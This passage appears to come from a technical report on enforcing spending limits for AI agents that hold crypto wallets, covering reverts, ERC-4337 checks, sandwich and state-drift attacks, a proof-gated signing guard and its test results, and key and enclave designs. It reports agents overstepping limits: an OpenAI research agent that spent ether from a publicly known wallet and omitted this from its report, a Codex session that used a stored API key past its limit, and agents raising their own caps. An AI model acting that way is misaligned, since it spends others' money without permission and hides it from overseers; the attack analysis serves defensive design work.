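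Dongol concludes that an agent should spend its budgets before untrusted content arrives. For money, this works best with fixed payments. The company could pay a monthly subscription before the agent opens that day's email, so that an injected instruction couldn't block the payment. But an attacker could still take whatever remains under the cap, which in the example wallet is 460 USDC after a 40 USDC subscription. An agent that pays invoices can't use this order, because it has to read an invoice to know what it owes.

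Separate budgets would help more. Dongol's monitor can keep a separate count for each tool, and a wallet could keep one for each payee. With 200 USDC a day for the supplier, 200 for the cloud provider and 100 for trading, malicious trades couldn't use up the supplier's share. An attacker could still use up that share by overpaying the supplier, but the company would then have a credit with a business it knows.

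The narrowest budget allows one specific payment. With MetaMask's rules, the director could sign a delegation that permits a single call, with the exact contract and calldata for sending 40 USDC to the supplier. Dongol analyzes a similar arrangement in which a person approves the exact text of each reply. An injected call can then send only the approved reply, and every approved reply still goes out as long as the model eventually stops obeying injected instructions. Similarly, a compromised model could pay the supplier's invoice sooner than planned but couldn't spend that budget on anything else. The drawback is that the director has to sign for each invoice.

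## Transactions that fail when a rule is broken

Every rule in the example wallet's pseudocode ends in "revert", so if the agent requests 150 USDC for the supplier, the EVM cancels the request and the 10,000 USDC doesn't move. The company still pays a fee for the attempt. Some bad results, such as a poor price on a trade, only appear once the trade has run, so checking the request beforehand can't prevent them.

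### What a revert undoes

One transaction can set off a chain of calls. When the agent buys WETH, its request goes to the wallet, the wallet calls the exchange, and the exchange calls the USDC contract to collect the money. If the exchange's code then reverts, the EVM does the following:

1. It stops the exchange's code.
2. It restores all the balances and stored data that the call to the exchange changed, including the USDC contract's table, and discards the log entries from that call.
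3. It returns a zero to the wallet's code, which means that the call failed, sometimes with an error message.
4. It carries on with the wallet's code.

*EIP-140* (Beregszaszi and Mushegian, 2017) proposed the REVERT instruction, which lets a contract cancel its changes when a rule is broken. Before that, a contract could do this only by running out of gas or executing an invalid instruction, and the sender lost all the remaining gas and got no explanation. REVERT doesn't use up the remaining gas, so a payment that fails at the whitelist check normally costs less than one that goes through.

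A programmer can easily overlook the last step. Before the trade, the wallet approved the exchange for 100 USDC and raised "spent today" by 100. Both changes happened outside the call that failed, so the failure did not undo them. If the wallet's code ignored the zero and finished normally, the approval would remain and the company would lose 100 USDC of its daily cap to a trade that never happened. Trail of Bits, a security company that has audited dozens of ERC-4337 accounts, published sample code that reverts the wallet's own call whenever the inner call fails (*Six mistakes in ERC-4337 smart accounts*, 2026). With that check after every call, a batch of calls either succeeds completely or changes nothing.

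Ethereum deducts the fee and advances the sender's transaction count before it runs any contract code, and a revert reverses neither. If the count were reversed, anyone could resubmit the same signed transaction and make the sender pay a second fee. A refused payment therefore can't go through later unless the agent signs a new transaction. For example, if a 90 USDC payment fails at 23:50 because it would exceed the daily cap, the agent has to sign another after midnight.

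The fees for failed requests can add up. At the earlier example's gas price, every transaction costs at least 0.000252 ether, or 63 cents if ether costs 2,500 dollars. At that rate, 1,000 forbidden payment requests from a compromised model would cost the company at least 630 dollars, which is more than the daily cap on USDC spending. The company would lose this money even though the attacker wouldn't normally receive it. The simplest protection is to keep very little ether in the account that pays the fees.

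Base's *Fees, Ordering, and Lifecycle* describes transactions with conditions attached, such as the last block in which they can be included. Such a transaction is considered for a block only once every condition holds. This can save fees, because a transaction that never gets into a block costs nothing. But the sender sets the conditions, so they can't restrict a compromised sender.

### Where an ERC-4337 account checks

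Buterin and colleagues specified that the EntryPoint contract validates every request in a bundle before it executes any of them. This order could let payments exceed the daily cap if a wallet checked the cap only during validation. Suppose the agent has spent 450 USDC today and an attacker submits two payments of 50 USDC in the same bundle. If the wallet raised its spending counter only during execution, both payments would pass validation against the old total of 450, and the day's spending would reach 550 USDC. The example wallet's `pay` function avoids this by checking the cap and raising the counter together during execution, when the requests run one after another.

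Validation code can also read very little information. *ERC-7562* (Weiss, Tirosh and colleagues, 2023) sets rules meant to guarantee that a request waiting in the public pool will pay its fee when a bundler includes it. The rules bar validation code from reading the time or the block number. It may read the account's own data, but in other contracts it can generally read only entries tied to the account. Without these limits, a change in one exchange's price could invalidate thousands of waiting requests at once, and bundlers would have processed them without earning a fee.

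For the example wallet, the rules work out like this:

| Rule | During validation | During execution |
|---|---|---|
| The agent key signed the request | Yes | Already done |
| The payee is on the whitelist | Possible | Yes |
| The amount is at most 100 USDC | Possible | Yes |
| The day's total is at most 500 USDC | No, it needs the date and the bundle's earlier requests | Yes |
| A trade returns enough WETH | No, the trade hasn't happened | Yes, after the trade |

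Checking the payee and the amount during validation saves money, because a bundler drops a request that fails validation and nobody pays a fee. Once validation succeeds, the bundler collects its fee even if execution reverts. Trail of Bits points out that a malicious bundler can profit from an account whose validation accepts requests that are bound to fail. The wallet should still enforce every rule during execution, because the early check only saves fees.

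The fee settings need a limit as well. Trail of Bits describes accounts that verified the signature on the requested action but not on the fee settings, which allowed a bundler to raise the fee and keep the difference. Even if the signature covers the fee, a thief with the agent key could sign an inflated fee and act as the bundler who collects it. Trail of Bits recommends capping these settings, which is especially important for an agent's wallet because its USDC caps don't count gas.

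If one account's execution fails, the EntryPoint continues with the next request, so a stranger's failed payment doesn't cancel the company's. The company can use the error to distinguish the two kinds of failure. According to MetaMask's *User operation reverted*, errors from the EntryPoint have codes such as AA23, while an execution that fails without returning a reason appears only as "0x". The wallet's code should therefore return a reason, such as "payee not listed", so that the director can quickly recognize a supplier he forgot to add.

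An attacker can sometimes make a valid request fail. *Improving UserOperation Execution Safety in EntryPoint v0.9*, from the erc4337 newsletter, describes a flaw in earlier versions of EntryPoint that let an attacker, under specific conditions, force correctly signed requests to revert even though gas was still charged. Nobody could steal funds this way, and version 0.9 fixed the flaw.

### Four requests to the example wallet

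Suppose the agent has spent nothing today and sends four requests in this order:

| Request | Whitelist | Caps | Result | "Spent today" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 USDC to the supplier | Passes | Passes | The supplier receives 40 USDC | 40 |
| 1 USDC to an address from an email | Payee not listed | Not reached | Reverts | 40 |
| 150 USDC to the supplier | Passes | Above 100 | Reverts | 40 |
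| 100 USDC for WETH, just after the price has jumped | Passes | Passes | The wallet receives far too little WETH | 140 |

The wallet can check the three payments before any money moves, because the payee and the amount are in the request. For the trade, checking the request in advance is not enough. The request is what the company allows, but the amount of WETH that comes back depends on the state of the exchange when the trade runs.

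An attacker can change that state. Many exchanges on Ethereum hold a pool of two tokens and set the price with a formula that keeps the product of the two amounts constant. Suppose the pool is small, with 2,500 USDC and 1 WETH, so that the product is 2,500 and one WETH costs about 2,500 USDC. Leaving out the exchange's fee, the wallet expects this:

- After the trade the pool holds 2,600 USDC and must keep 2,500 / 2,600 = 0.9615 WETH. The wallet receives the other 0.0385 WETH, worth about 96 USDC.

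The attacker sees the pending trade and gets a transaction of his own processed first:

1. He pays 2,500 USDC into the pool and takes out 0.5 WETH. The pool now has 5,000 USDC and 0.5 WETH.
2. The wallet's trade runs. The pool now has 5,100 USDC and must keep 2,500 / 5,100 = 0.4902 WETH, so the wallet receives 0.0098 WETH, worth about 25 USDC at the original price.
3. The attacker sells his 0.5 WETH back to the pool for about 2,575 USDC.

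The attacker makes about 75 USDC, nearly all of it at the company's expense. Traders call this a sandwich attack. With an exchange fee of 0.3% per trade, he would still make about 67 USDC before gas. In a pool a hundred times larger, the fees would cost him more than he could gain from attacking a 100 USDC trade, so choosing an exchange with a large pool already gives some protection.

To refuse the bad trade, the wallet needs a post-condition, which is a check that runs after the agent's calls and reverts them if the result is outside stated bounds:

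```
before = WETH balance of THIS_WALLET
make the call
received = WETH balance of THIS_WALLET - before
if received < minimum: revert
```

If the trade must return at least 0.038 WETH, the attack makes it fail. The revert returns the 100 USDC and resets "spent today" to 40, even though the check ran after the trade. The attacker's purchase was a separate transaction, so it is not reverted, and he pays fees to undo it.

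Exchange functions often let the caller set the minimum amount a trade must return, but a compromised model can set it to zero. A minimum that the director writes into the account is a hard constraint, but it goes out of date whenever the market moves. The wallet could calculate the minimum from an oracle's price, or a separate program that the agent doesn't control could calculate it for each trade.

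### When the chain changes after the check

State drift is a change in the chain's state between when a transaction is checked and when it executes. A price can move, an exchange's administrator can install new code, or a token's owner can raise its transfer fee. The result of an accurate check may therefore be out of date by then.

A wallet can simulate a transaction on a copy of the current state and show the user the result, but the real result can differ if the state changes before the transaction runs. ScamSniffer's *Transaction Simulation Spoofing* reports that one person who relied on a simulation lost 143.45 ether, about $460,895. A phishing site offered a small "claim" of ether, and the simulation showed the payment arriving. The attackers then changed their contract's state. About 30 seconds later the victim signed, and the same function emptied the wallet. Cyware's *New Web3 attack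 exploits transaction simulations to steal crypto* (2025) credits the discovery to ScamSniffer, which sells protection against such scams, so the details depend on one company's account.

ScamSniffer recommends that wallets refresh their simulations more often and show how old they are. Refreshing more often leaves less time for an attack, but an attacker can still act between the last refresh and the execution. A whitelist would have stopped this theft without any simulation, since nobody would have listed the phishing site's contract. A whitelist can't help when the state changes in a contract that is already listed.

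A check outside the blockchain can also misread the transaction. *WalletProbe* (2025) tested browser wallets and found 14 that failed to warn about a malicious function if the attacker slightly changed the format of the calldata, for example by leaving out the "0x" at the start. The software that sent the transaction to the network restored the normal format, so the malicious call still worked. A contract account doesn't have this problem because it checks the same bytes it executes.

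Alqithami ranks agents with mandatory simulation and an off-chain policy engine above those with only on-chain lists and limits. His higher level keeps all the on-chain controls, so the ranking supports adding simulation to a whitelist but doesn't show whether simulation could replace one.

### From a simulation to a checked result

*Proof-Gated Signing* is a September 2026 preprint by a single author, the independent researcher Bravish Ghosh. It describes a guard, a program between the agent and the signing key, that turns a simulation into post-conditions. For each batch of calls the agent proposes, the guard takes these steps:

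1. **Simulate.** It runs the batch on a copy of the chain and records what happens to the wallet's balances, its approvals and the contracts it owns.
2. **Check the structure.** It refuses the batch if money goes to an ordinary account that isn't a whitelisted payee, if an untrusted contract keeps an approval, if a contract that the wallet owns gets a new owner, or if tokens without a known price move in or out.
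3. **Check the value.** It refuses the batch if the wallet would lose too much at any plausible price.
4. **Derive bounds.** It sets a lower limit on the change in each balance. No more may leave than in the simulation, and at least 99% of the simulated income must arrive.
5. **Check the bounds.** It proves that every result within the bounds satisfies the value policy. If the proof fails, it removes the 1% tolerance and tries again, and if that fails too, it refuses.
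6. **Sign.** It signs one transaction that contains both the batch and the bounds.

The wallet's contract then records its balances, runs the batch, checks the bounds and reverts everything if any of them fails.

For the value checks, the guard uses an SMT solver, a program that searches for values that meet a set of mathematical conditions or proves that none exist. The guard uses it to look for a price and a result that would break the policy. If the solver finds them, the guard can give the agent a concrete reason for refusing. According to the preprint, a simpler calculation would be enough for the current policy, but the solver will be useful for more complicated ones.

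The policy depends on two quantities. Let Δₐ be the change in the wallet's balance of token *a*, let *p*ₐ be the token's price, and let πₐ be the amount credited as payments to whitelisted payees. Then

- unexplained loss: *L* = −Σ Δₐ*p*ₐ − Σ πₐ*p*ₐ
- outflow other than payments: *V* = Σ (max(−Δₐ, 0) − πₐ)*p*ₐ

and a batch is acceptable if

*L* ≤ *sV* + *f*  and  *W* + *L* ≤ *M*

where *W* is the loss from earlier in the session. The tests used *s* = 3%, *f* = 25 dollars and a session budget *M* of 5,000 dollars, and allowed each price to be off by 0.5%. A 40 USDC invoice gives *L* = 40 − 40 = 0, because the supplier received everything that left.

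For the 100 USDC trade, the simulation returns 0.0385 WETH. At the worst-case prices of 1.005 dollars for USDC and 2,487.50 for WETH, the loss is about 4.83 dollars. The policy allows about 28, so the trade passes. The guard then sets the lower limit at 99% of the simulated amount, or 0.0381 WETH. A trade that just met this limit would lose about 5.78 dollars at the same prices, which is still acceptable, so the guard signs. If the sandwich attack follows, the wallet would receive only 0.0098 WETH, which is below the limit, so it reverts the trade.

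### The theorem and what it assumes

Let *c* be the list of lower limits on the balance changes. The theorem in *Proof-Gated Signing* begins with what the solver has to establish, which is that for every price list *p* in the allowed range and every result Δ ≥ *c*,

*L*(Δ, *p*) ≤ *sV*(*c*, *p*) + *f*  and  *W* + *L*(Δ, *p*) ≤ *M*.

If the solver has established this and the checked transaction completes without reverting, the actual result satisfies the value policy at every price in the range. Every credited payee has also received at least the credited amount, every approval the wallet checked is within its limit, and the wallet still owns every contract it owned before. All this holds whatever happened on the chain between simulation and execution.

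The proof begins with the wallet's contract, which reverts unless Δ ≥ *c*, so any transaction that completes has a result the solver has already covered. The contract runs the batch and the checks in a single transaction, so nobody else's transaction can come between them. Using *V*(*c*, *p*) in the condition is safe because the worst permitted result is exactly at the limits. Each extra dollar the wallet keeps lowers *L* by a dollar but lowers the allowed loss by at most three cents.

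The theorem relies on five assumptions:

- The guard works correctly and keeps the signing key, so the agent can't sign anything itself.
- The wallet's contract carries out the checks correctly.
- The tokens that the guard tracks report their balances truthfully.
- The true prices are within the assumed range.
- The policy matches what the owner wants.

The assumption about the key matters most for an agent's wallet. The test wallet also had a function that ran calls without post-conditions, so anyone with the guard's key could skip its checks. In the example wallet, a thief with the agent's key still faces the whitelist and the caps. An ERC-4337 account could enforce the guard's checks if its validation accepted only requests that use the checked function, but the preprint leaves this for future work. Even then, a thief could sign very loose bounds, so the account would still need its own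 whitelist and caps.

Some of the structural rules also have weaker protection. The guard checks for approvals and for ether sent by inner calls only in the simulation, so later drift could change the ether transfers or create an approval that the simulation didn't show. The theorem doesn't cover tokens the guard isn't tracking or signed approvals that never pass through a transaction.

### Results on 260 scripted scenarios

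The test used a simulated market with four tokens, several exchanges and a wallet holding about $1.85 million. Ghosh wrote 14 kinds of attack and 12 kinds of legitimate activity, with ten variants of each. He counted an attack as harmful if, with no defense in place, it sent more than a dollar to the attacker or to an address from which nobody could recover it, or if it gave the attacker control of the wallet's vault. He measured harm from balances, so the results didn't depend on a defense's own definition of harm.

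| Defense | Harmful scenarios prevented | Legitimate scenarios passed | Total loss to attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 140 | 100% | $12.18 million |
| Simulation and policy check, no post-conditions | 57.9% | 97.5% | $855,000 |
| Static whitelist | 71.4% | 83.3% | $558,000 |
| Proof-Gated Signing without payee checks | 86.4% | 97.5% | $80,000 |
| Proof-Gated Signing | 131 of 140 (93.6%) | 97.5% | $42,000 |

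The nine attacks that got past the full guard all drained funds slowly without breaking its rules, and the three legitimate requests it blocked were all large trades (a later section covers both). The whitelist blocked 20 legitimate trades because they used an exchange that wasn't on the list.

Fifty of the harmful scenarios involved state drift. Simulation alone missed all fifty, and the whitelist missed forty. With the full guard, no attacker gained anything:

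| What changed after the check | Outcome with the guard |
|---|---|
| An attacker sandwiched a trade that had no minimum | 10 of 10 reverted |
| The administrator of an exchange installed code that drains customers | 10 of 10 reverted |
| A token's owner raised its transfer fee to 30–90% before a sale | 10 of 10 reverted |
| A token's owner raised the fee from zero to 30–90% before a payment | 10 of 10 reverted |
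| An attacker read the bounds in the pending transaction and traded as far as they allowed | 10 of 10 completed, with no gain |

A wallet may need to check more than its own balance, as the payment with a raised fee shows. The wallet sent exactly the intended amount, so its balance changed as it had in the simulation, but the payee received only 10% to 70% of that amount and the token's owner took the rest. Only the check on the payee's balance caught this, and without it all ten attacks succeeded.

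An independent audit had found a related flaw in the first draft. The guard credited payees with the amount written in the calldata, even if they received less, so a token's transfer fee could go to an attacker without appearing as a loss. Ghosh corrected this and added the raised-fee payment to the tests. The audit also found that the draft attributed every simulation failure to drift, although the slow drain defeats simulation too. It further noted that none of the drift attacks in the suite had been designed to get around the guard, and Ghosh added the attacker who reads the bounds in response.

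That attacker took between $13,300 and $32,300 per scenario when the wallet had no defense. With the guard, the 1% tolerance limited his gains so much that the exchange's fees made every attempt unprofitable. He might have made money in a shallower pool or with a wider tolerance. The preprint estimates that such an attacker can take up to about the tolerance, which at 1% is $1,000 on a trade returning $100,000.

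The checks added a median of about 41,000 gas to each batch, an increase of 46%. At 10 gwei and $2,500 per ether, that costs about a dollar. This hardly matters for a large trade, but it adds 2.5% to a 40 USDC invoice, which can already be checked in advance with a whitelist and a cap. The guard's decision took a median of 0.16 seconds.

The headline rates depend heavily on which attacks Ghosh included. Without the fifty drift scenarios, the whitelist would have prevented all 90 remaining attacks, while simulation and the full guard would each have prevented 81. The design of the suite helps the whitelist, because most of the attacks used unlisted contracts. It also helps the full guard, because five of the 14 kinds of attack were drift. The confidence interval of 88% to 97% is less informative than it looks, because the ten variants of an attack nearly always ended the same way. A rerun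 reproduced all 1,300 results, but it used the same code, so it wasn't an independent replication.

These results don't show how much drift a real agent would meet. The preprint didn't replay past thefts or measure how often real transactions change between simulation and execution, and Ghosh names that measurement as the most valuable next step. The drift results are still useful because the theorem explains them. A wallet that reverts whenever it receives less than a set minimum will do so regardless of who designed the test.

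### An LLM reviewer misled by a clean simulation

Ghosh also had Claude Opus 5.5 review the proposed transactions in 120 of the scenarios, half of them harmful. The model saw the user's task and a readable version of each call, and answered "allow" or "deny". In a second run it also saw the simulation results. It prevented 58.3% of the attacks in each run, while the full guard prevented 93.3% of the same attacks.

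The equal totals hide large differences between attacks. Each figure below is out of five:

| Attack | Reviewer | Reviewer with simulation | Full guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment straight to the attacker | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Fake exchange that pays out 1% | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Sandwich attack | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Exchange whose code changes after the check | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Fake bridge | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The simulation exposed the fake exchange because it showed how little would come back. But it made the reviewer worse at refusing trades on the exchange whose code was about to change. The reviewer refused three of those five trades without a simulation but approved all five with one. The simulation ran before the administrator replaced the code, so it showed an ordinary trade. Five variants are too few to measure the size of this effect, but the cause is fairly clear. A company that gives its reviewer a simulation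 should also tell it how easily the result could change.

The reviewer usually refused trades with a minimum of zero before any attacker had acted, because it identified a risk that a simulation can't show. Without the simulation, it also refused all five legitimate trades with no minimum. The full guard let these trades through safely by adding its own minimum.

In the 20 live-model episodes described earlier, both models ignored a forged invoice and a promoted fake exchange. When a planted instruction demanded an extra fee, Opus made the trade without paying it and Haiku abandoned the task. Haiku also reported trying to follow a fake token giveaway that would have emptied the wallet, but the agent's safety filter blocked it. The guard refused the fake-bridge deposits and two malformed proposals from Haiku that would have reverted on the blockchain anyway. None of these episodes involved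 state drift, so the evidence for post-conditions comes from the scripted attacks and the theorem.

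## Keys, administrators and bugs that can undo the limits

A thief with the director's owner key could empty the example wallet in one transaction, because the code is designed to let the owner withdraw freely. The whitelist, caps and post-conditions would not stop the theft, since they apply only to requests signed with the agent key.

The second of the five premises behind the daily limit is fairly secure, because the code never receives the model's reasoning. The other four depend on what else the agent can access, who can change the rules, whether the code is correct and whether the blockchain works.

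### Other ways to the money

An agent that has no money for a task, or has reached its cap, may find another account to spend from. A version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did this during internal training on 26 June 2026, according to Engadget's *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task*. Its task was to update a crypto trading prototype and deploy contracts on Sepolia, a test version of Ethereum where deployment still costs a fee. OpenAI had not given it a funded wallet or permission to spend from an account it found by itself.

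*A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that the model first tried to get free test tokens and failed. It then checked 362 addresses linked to publicly known recovery phrases, which are lists of words that unlock an account, and found one with enough ether. The logs show that the model considered whether it had permission and decided that the spending was acceptable because the phrase was public and the tokens had no cash value. It finished the task and left the spending out of its final report. OpenAI discovered the spending on 25 September, during an audit of earlier runs.

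The loss was trivial, and no outside attacker had misled the model. A cap on the agent's own wallet would not have prevented the incident, because the ether came from somebody else's account. This kind of search could not turn up a private key for the example wallet, because the wallet has none. The owner key is an ordinary key, though, so if the director keeps its recovery phrase in a file the agent can read, the agent effectively has the owner key too.

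One user describes a similar problem with an ordinary bill in *My codex session hit its subscription limit*. A session of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, reached its subscription limit and then wrote scripts that called OpenAI's pay-per-use service, using a key stored in a settings file in the working folder. The scripts made 1,917 requests in one day, which cost about $453 and triggered three automatic card recharges. The month's bill came to $812.47, although the user had set a limit of $600. Nobody has independently confirmed this account.

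The remedy in both cases is to restrict what the agent can reach. The company should run the agent on a machine that holds no recovery phrase, password or payment key except the agent key, and should block network connections the agent doesn't need. After the Sepolia incident, OpenAI added protections against internet access in similar tests and alerts to security staff if a model gets online without permission.

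Some payments don't require the payer to send a transaction. Fireblocks, a company that manages crypto wallets for businesses, describes an agent that pays for x402 services with a signed message in the EIP-712 format. The message authorizes a token transfer, and the seller's payment service later submits it to the blockchain and pays the gas fee. If the agent's software held the key to an ordinary account, a check that examined only the account's outgoing transactions would miss these payments. Fireblocks avoids this by holding the key and applying its rules before it signs the message.

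The example wallet treats messages signed with the agent key as invalid, so it can't pay this way. The company could let the agent move up to 20 USDC a day to an ordinary account and pay x402 sellers from there. Those transfers would count toward the daily cap, but the whitelist wouldn't control where the money went next. A compromised model could send that account's whole balance to the attacker, so the company should keep the balance low.

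The wallet's own code can also contain a function that bypasses the limits, such as a general "execute" function or one left over from an earlier version. To find such a function, a programmer has to list every function that can move tokens, grant an approval or call another contract, and check who may use each one.

### Who can change the rules

One signature with the owner key can raise a cap or extend the whitelist. If the contract is upgradable and the same key authorizes upgrades, one signature can also install new code that removes every rule. A strict cap on the agent's key gives little protection if a less carefully guarded key can replace the code that enforces it.

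The agent must not be able to reach the owner key or anything else that the director uses to approve changes. *I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026) found that agents raised their own spending caps when approval ran through a channel they could reach. The remedy is for the director to approve changes on a trusted device outside the agent's control.

The paper also proves that such a device is necessary. If a person can contact a service only through a computer that the agent controls, no procedure can both accept every approval from an honest person and reject every approval that the person didn't give.

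A trusted device must also be able to give the service evidence that it generated the approval key, a process called attestation. Otherwise, an agent could create its own key and register it as the director's. Breckenridge and colleagues therefore consider common solutions such as authenticator apps and hardware wallets insufficient. Their prototype, Countersign, uses the attestation built into Android and Apple phones and asks the person to press a button or pass a biometric check.

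For the example wallet, the main risk comes at registration. If the director lets the agent set up the contract, a compromised model could enter an attacker's address as the owner. He can prevent this by setting up the contract from a computer that the agent has never controlled and comparing the owner's address with the one on his device. The contract will then recognize the right key from that point on.

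A trusted device doesn't ensure that the director understands what he approves, a problem the paper doesn't address. Agents often prepare transactions for people to sign, and a compromised model could describe a request as raising the cap to 800 USDC when the calldata sets it to 8,000. The device should therefore decode the calldata itself and display the new cap.

A second person can catch some of these mistakes. Fireblocks advises companies to require two approvals for any change to a spending policy. A thief then has to compromise two people or their devices. However, two careless approvers may still sign the same misleading request.

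A delay gives the company time to notice a bad change after somebody has approved it. For example, the wallet's code could make every code upgrade and every increase in the agent's powers wait 48 hours. Withdrawals with the owner key would need the same delay, because a thief with that key could otherwise take the money immediately without raising a cap. Lowering a cap or disabling the agent key should still take effect at once.

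A thief who stole both keys could still use the agent key within the old limits during the 48-hour wait. By the bound for fixed periods, he could send at most 500 × (2 + 1) = 1,500 USDC, and only to the listed payees and the exchange. The other 8,500 USDC would still be there if somebody cancelled his request in time.

Cancelling requires a separate key, preferably one that can't withdraw money or loosen a rule. The company also needs a way to replace a stolen owner key, such as having several people approve a new one. Otherwise the thief could keep submitting withdrawals and the company could keep cancelling them, with neither able to get the rest of the money out. None of this helps if nobody looks at pending changes for a week, so the company should send alerts to someone other than the agent, which could ignore or delete them if compromised.

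### Faults in the code and the chain

Even if nobody can tamper with the rules, the code may not implement them correctly. Yaroshuk and Kobakhidze's audit of MetaMask's Delegation Framework gives examples in its 13 findings, none of them critical. MetaMask fixed six and acknowledged the other seven.

One of the two findings rated "major" concerns the cap for multiple tokens. Under the token standard, a transfer function should return "true" when it succeeds. Some tokens return "false" when a transfer fails, instead of reverting. Neither the cap's code nor the account code that makes the transfer checked this value, so a failed payment could look successful.

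This fault doesn't let extra money leave. If the cap has already recorded the payment, the failed transfer still uses up the agent's allowance. The larger danger is that the company believes it has paid a supplier who has received nothing. The auditors recommended a separate procedure for token transfers that checks the returned value, as the standard SafeERC20 library does. MetaMask instead added a warning to its documentation, which leaves owners to find out how a token behaves before they allow it.

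The other major finding was the slow search through a long token list. In a design like MetaMask's fix, where the agent supplies the token's position, the code has to confirm that the token at that position is the one the agent is spending. Otherwise, a compromised model could choose the position with the loosest cap.

MetaMask's trading service signs a hash of the trade data and the signature's expiry time. A third finding was that the contract joined these two pieces of data without recording where one ended and the other began. Joining "12" and "3" gives the same result as joining "1" and "23", so in principle one signature could fit two different requests. The auditors couldn't construct a realistic attack, but MetaMask changed the encoding to remove the ambiguity.

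The auditors also noted that the agent can use the same signed trade data more than once before it expires, even within one block. MetaMask replied that this was acceptable, because the signature only has to show that the data came from its service. The signature therefore doesn't limit how many trades the agent makes, and an owner needs a cap or a limit on the number of calls to do that.

A company can catch some faults by attempting payments that should fail. On a test network, it could try to pay 101 USDC to the supplier, pay 1 USDC to a stranger and exceed the daily cap by the smallest possible amount. Normal use wouldn't reveal a missing check, because a well-behaved agent rarely attempts a forbidden payment. Tests can't cover every input, so short code and an independent audit are still worth having.

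Fixing a bug means either upgrading the contract or moving the money to a new one. Upgrading is quicker, but whoever can install the fix can also install code that has no spending limits. If nobody can upgrade the contract, the director has to withdraw the funds, set up another wallet and cancel any remaining approvals.

Faults in the virtual machine or the chain are a more remote danger on an established network. A bug in the EVM could make correct wallet code give the wrong result. The USDC contract's administrator could also install faulty token code. The company can't prevent either, but it can limit its losses by keeping less money in the wallet.

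Blockchains also sometimes replace their most recent blocks, which is called a reorganization. This doesn't loosen an on-chain cap, because the payment and the increase in "spent today" disappear together. But a system that pays on one chain after detecting a deposit on another may pay for a deposit that later disappears. *Letting Untrusted LLMs Sign Bitcoin Batches*, a post about a Bitcoin agent wallet, recommends that such systems wait for a minimum number of confirmations. The convention on Bitcoin is six blocks, while Ethereum takes about 13 minutes to finalize a payment.

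### A contract, a company's server or sealed hardware

The code that checks a payment against the spending rules can run on the blockchain, on a wallet company's servers or inside sealed hardware. All three may prevent a compromised model from breaking the rules, but they differ in who else could break them and in which rules they can enforce.

With a contract account, every computer that validates the chain runs the check, so no single server operator can approve a forbidden payment. The company still has to trust the contract's code, the owner key and the network. Outsiders can inspect the rules, so attackers can look for mistakes and suppliers can see the company's other payees. Complicated rules also cost more in gas fees.

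Fireblocks enforces spending rules on its own systems. The agent never holds a private key and has to ask Fireblocks to sign each payment. The rules can cap individual payments and total spending over a period, restrict recipients, and send large requests to a person for approval on a phone. These rules still apply if an attacker takes over the computer that runs the agent.

The agent's own software has no spending limit. It can check that its Fireblocks account, called a vault, has enough money for a payment. If it does, the payment goes through at whatever price the seller asks unless a policy rule forbids it. The customer's administrators can change those rules, and the customer has to trust Fireblocks to enforce them. The blockchain would accept a forbidden payment with a valid signature.

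Nobody can take more from a vault than it contains, whatever Fireblocks' rules allow, so Fireblocks recommends giving each agent a separate vault with a small balance and topping it up on a schedule. If the company put 500 USDC in the agent's vault and kept the other 9,500 elsewhere, a faulty policy could expose only the 500 and any later top-ups. Separate vaults also prevent a compromised agent from reaching another agent's money.

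Circle's policy service is narrower because its caps cover only USDC and EURC, though owners can also allow or block specific addresses. If either service goes offline, the agents that rely on it can't pay.

Sealed hardware, also called a trusted execution environment or enclave, runs a program in memory that the rest of the computer shouldn't be able to read or change. *Key Management for Autonomous AI Agents with Crypto Wallets* describes putting the private key and the entire agent inside an enclave. If the hardware isn't compromised, an attacker who takes over the server can't extract the key or alter the agent's code. This doesn't protect against prompt injection, though, because an agent that reads a malicious invoice inside the enclave can still pay it.

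PRECOP, a Bitcoin wallet design presented in *TEE-Hardened Autonomous Agent Wallet with Simplicity Pre-Execution*, leaves the model outside and puts only the check and the key in the enclave. It handles a payment in four steps:

1. The agent prepares an unsigned Bitcoin transaction.
2. The enclave replaces the agent's description of the wallet's locking rules with its own, so that the agent can't mislead it about what it is signing.
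3. It runs a spending rule written in Simplicity, a language for blockchain programs. The rule can check each recipient and amount in the transaction.
4. It signs only if the rule returns "true".

Bitcoin's current script language can't inspect where a transaction sends money, so PRECOP checks the destination before the transaction reaches the network. The owner therefore has to trust Amazon's Nitro enclave and key management service, because anyone who extracted the key could sign a forbidden payment and Bitcoin would accept it.

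The design includes a fallback that lets a group of human administrators take control after 144 blocks, or about 24 hours. They could then recover the money if the enclave stopped working. The fallback is much less useful against a thief who has extracted the key, because he can spend the money immediately.

If Bitcoin's users ever adopted Simplicity, every node could enforce the same programs, and the owner would no longer have to trust the enclave to apply the rule. PRECOP's developers don't assume this will happen, but they asked reviewers to look for cases where the enclave's version of Simplicity and a future network version might produce different results. Such a difference would break the fifth premise, because the virtual machine that approved the payment would not be following the network's specification.

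PRECOP's tests ran on a Bitcoin test network, where checking a transaction took less than 12 milliseconds. The tests show that the mechanism can work, but they didn't include attacks on the hardware.

The agent software built for PRECOP is less complete than the design. *Agentic Asset Execution Layer for PRECOP*, another version of the post on Bitcoin batches, explains that the software's spending check is ordinary Rust code. It doesn't yet run as a Simplicity program, so the company wouldn't get the formal guarantees that Simplicity is meant to provide. The check adds up the outside payments in a single transaction and compares the total with an allowance. By itself, it caps each transaction but doesn't limit total daily payments.

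For a batch of up to 25 transactions, a person must sign a summary that includes the destination, the number of transactions and the fee rate. The enclave verifies that signature before it signs the batch. The post's table also lists a request type called "SignLegacySweep", which signs for a simpler address without the wallet's rules and has no authorization requirement. If the program works as the table indicates, a compromised model that could contact the enclave directly could request a transfer of all the coins at that address. Applying the same check to that request type, or removing it, would fix this.

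The same post suggests using the enclave for Ethereum payments too, but the check would be less precise. A Bitcoin transaction lists its outputs, while an Ethereum transaction can set off a chain of contract calls that don't appear in its data. The enclave could whitelist contracts and cap the value sent, but it couldn't reliably predict everything the transaction would do. A contract account has an advantage because it can run the trade, check the resulting balances and revert if they break a limit.

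| | Contract account | Wallet company's service | Sealed hardware, as in PRECOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must be trusted | The contract's programmers, the owner and the network | The company that runs the service and the customer's administrators | The hardware provider, the cloud operator and the enclave's programmers |
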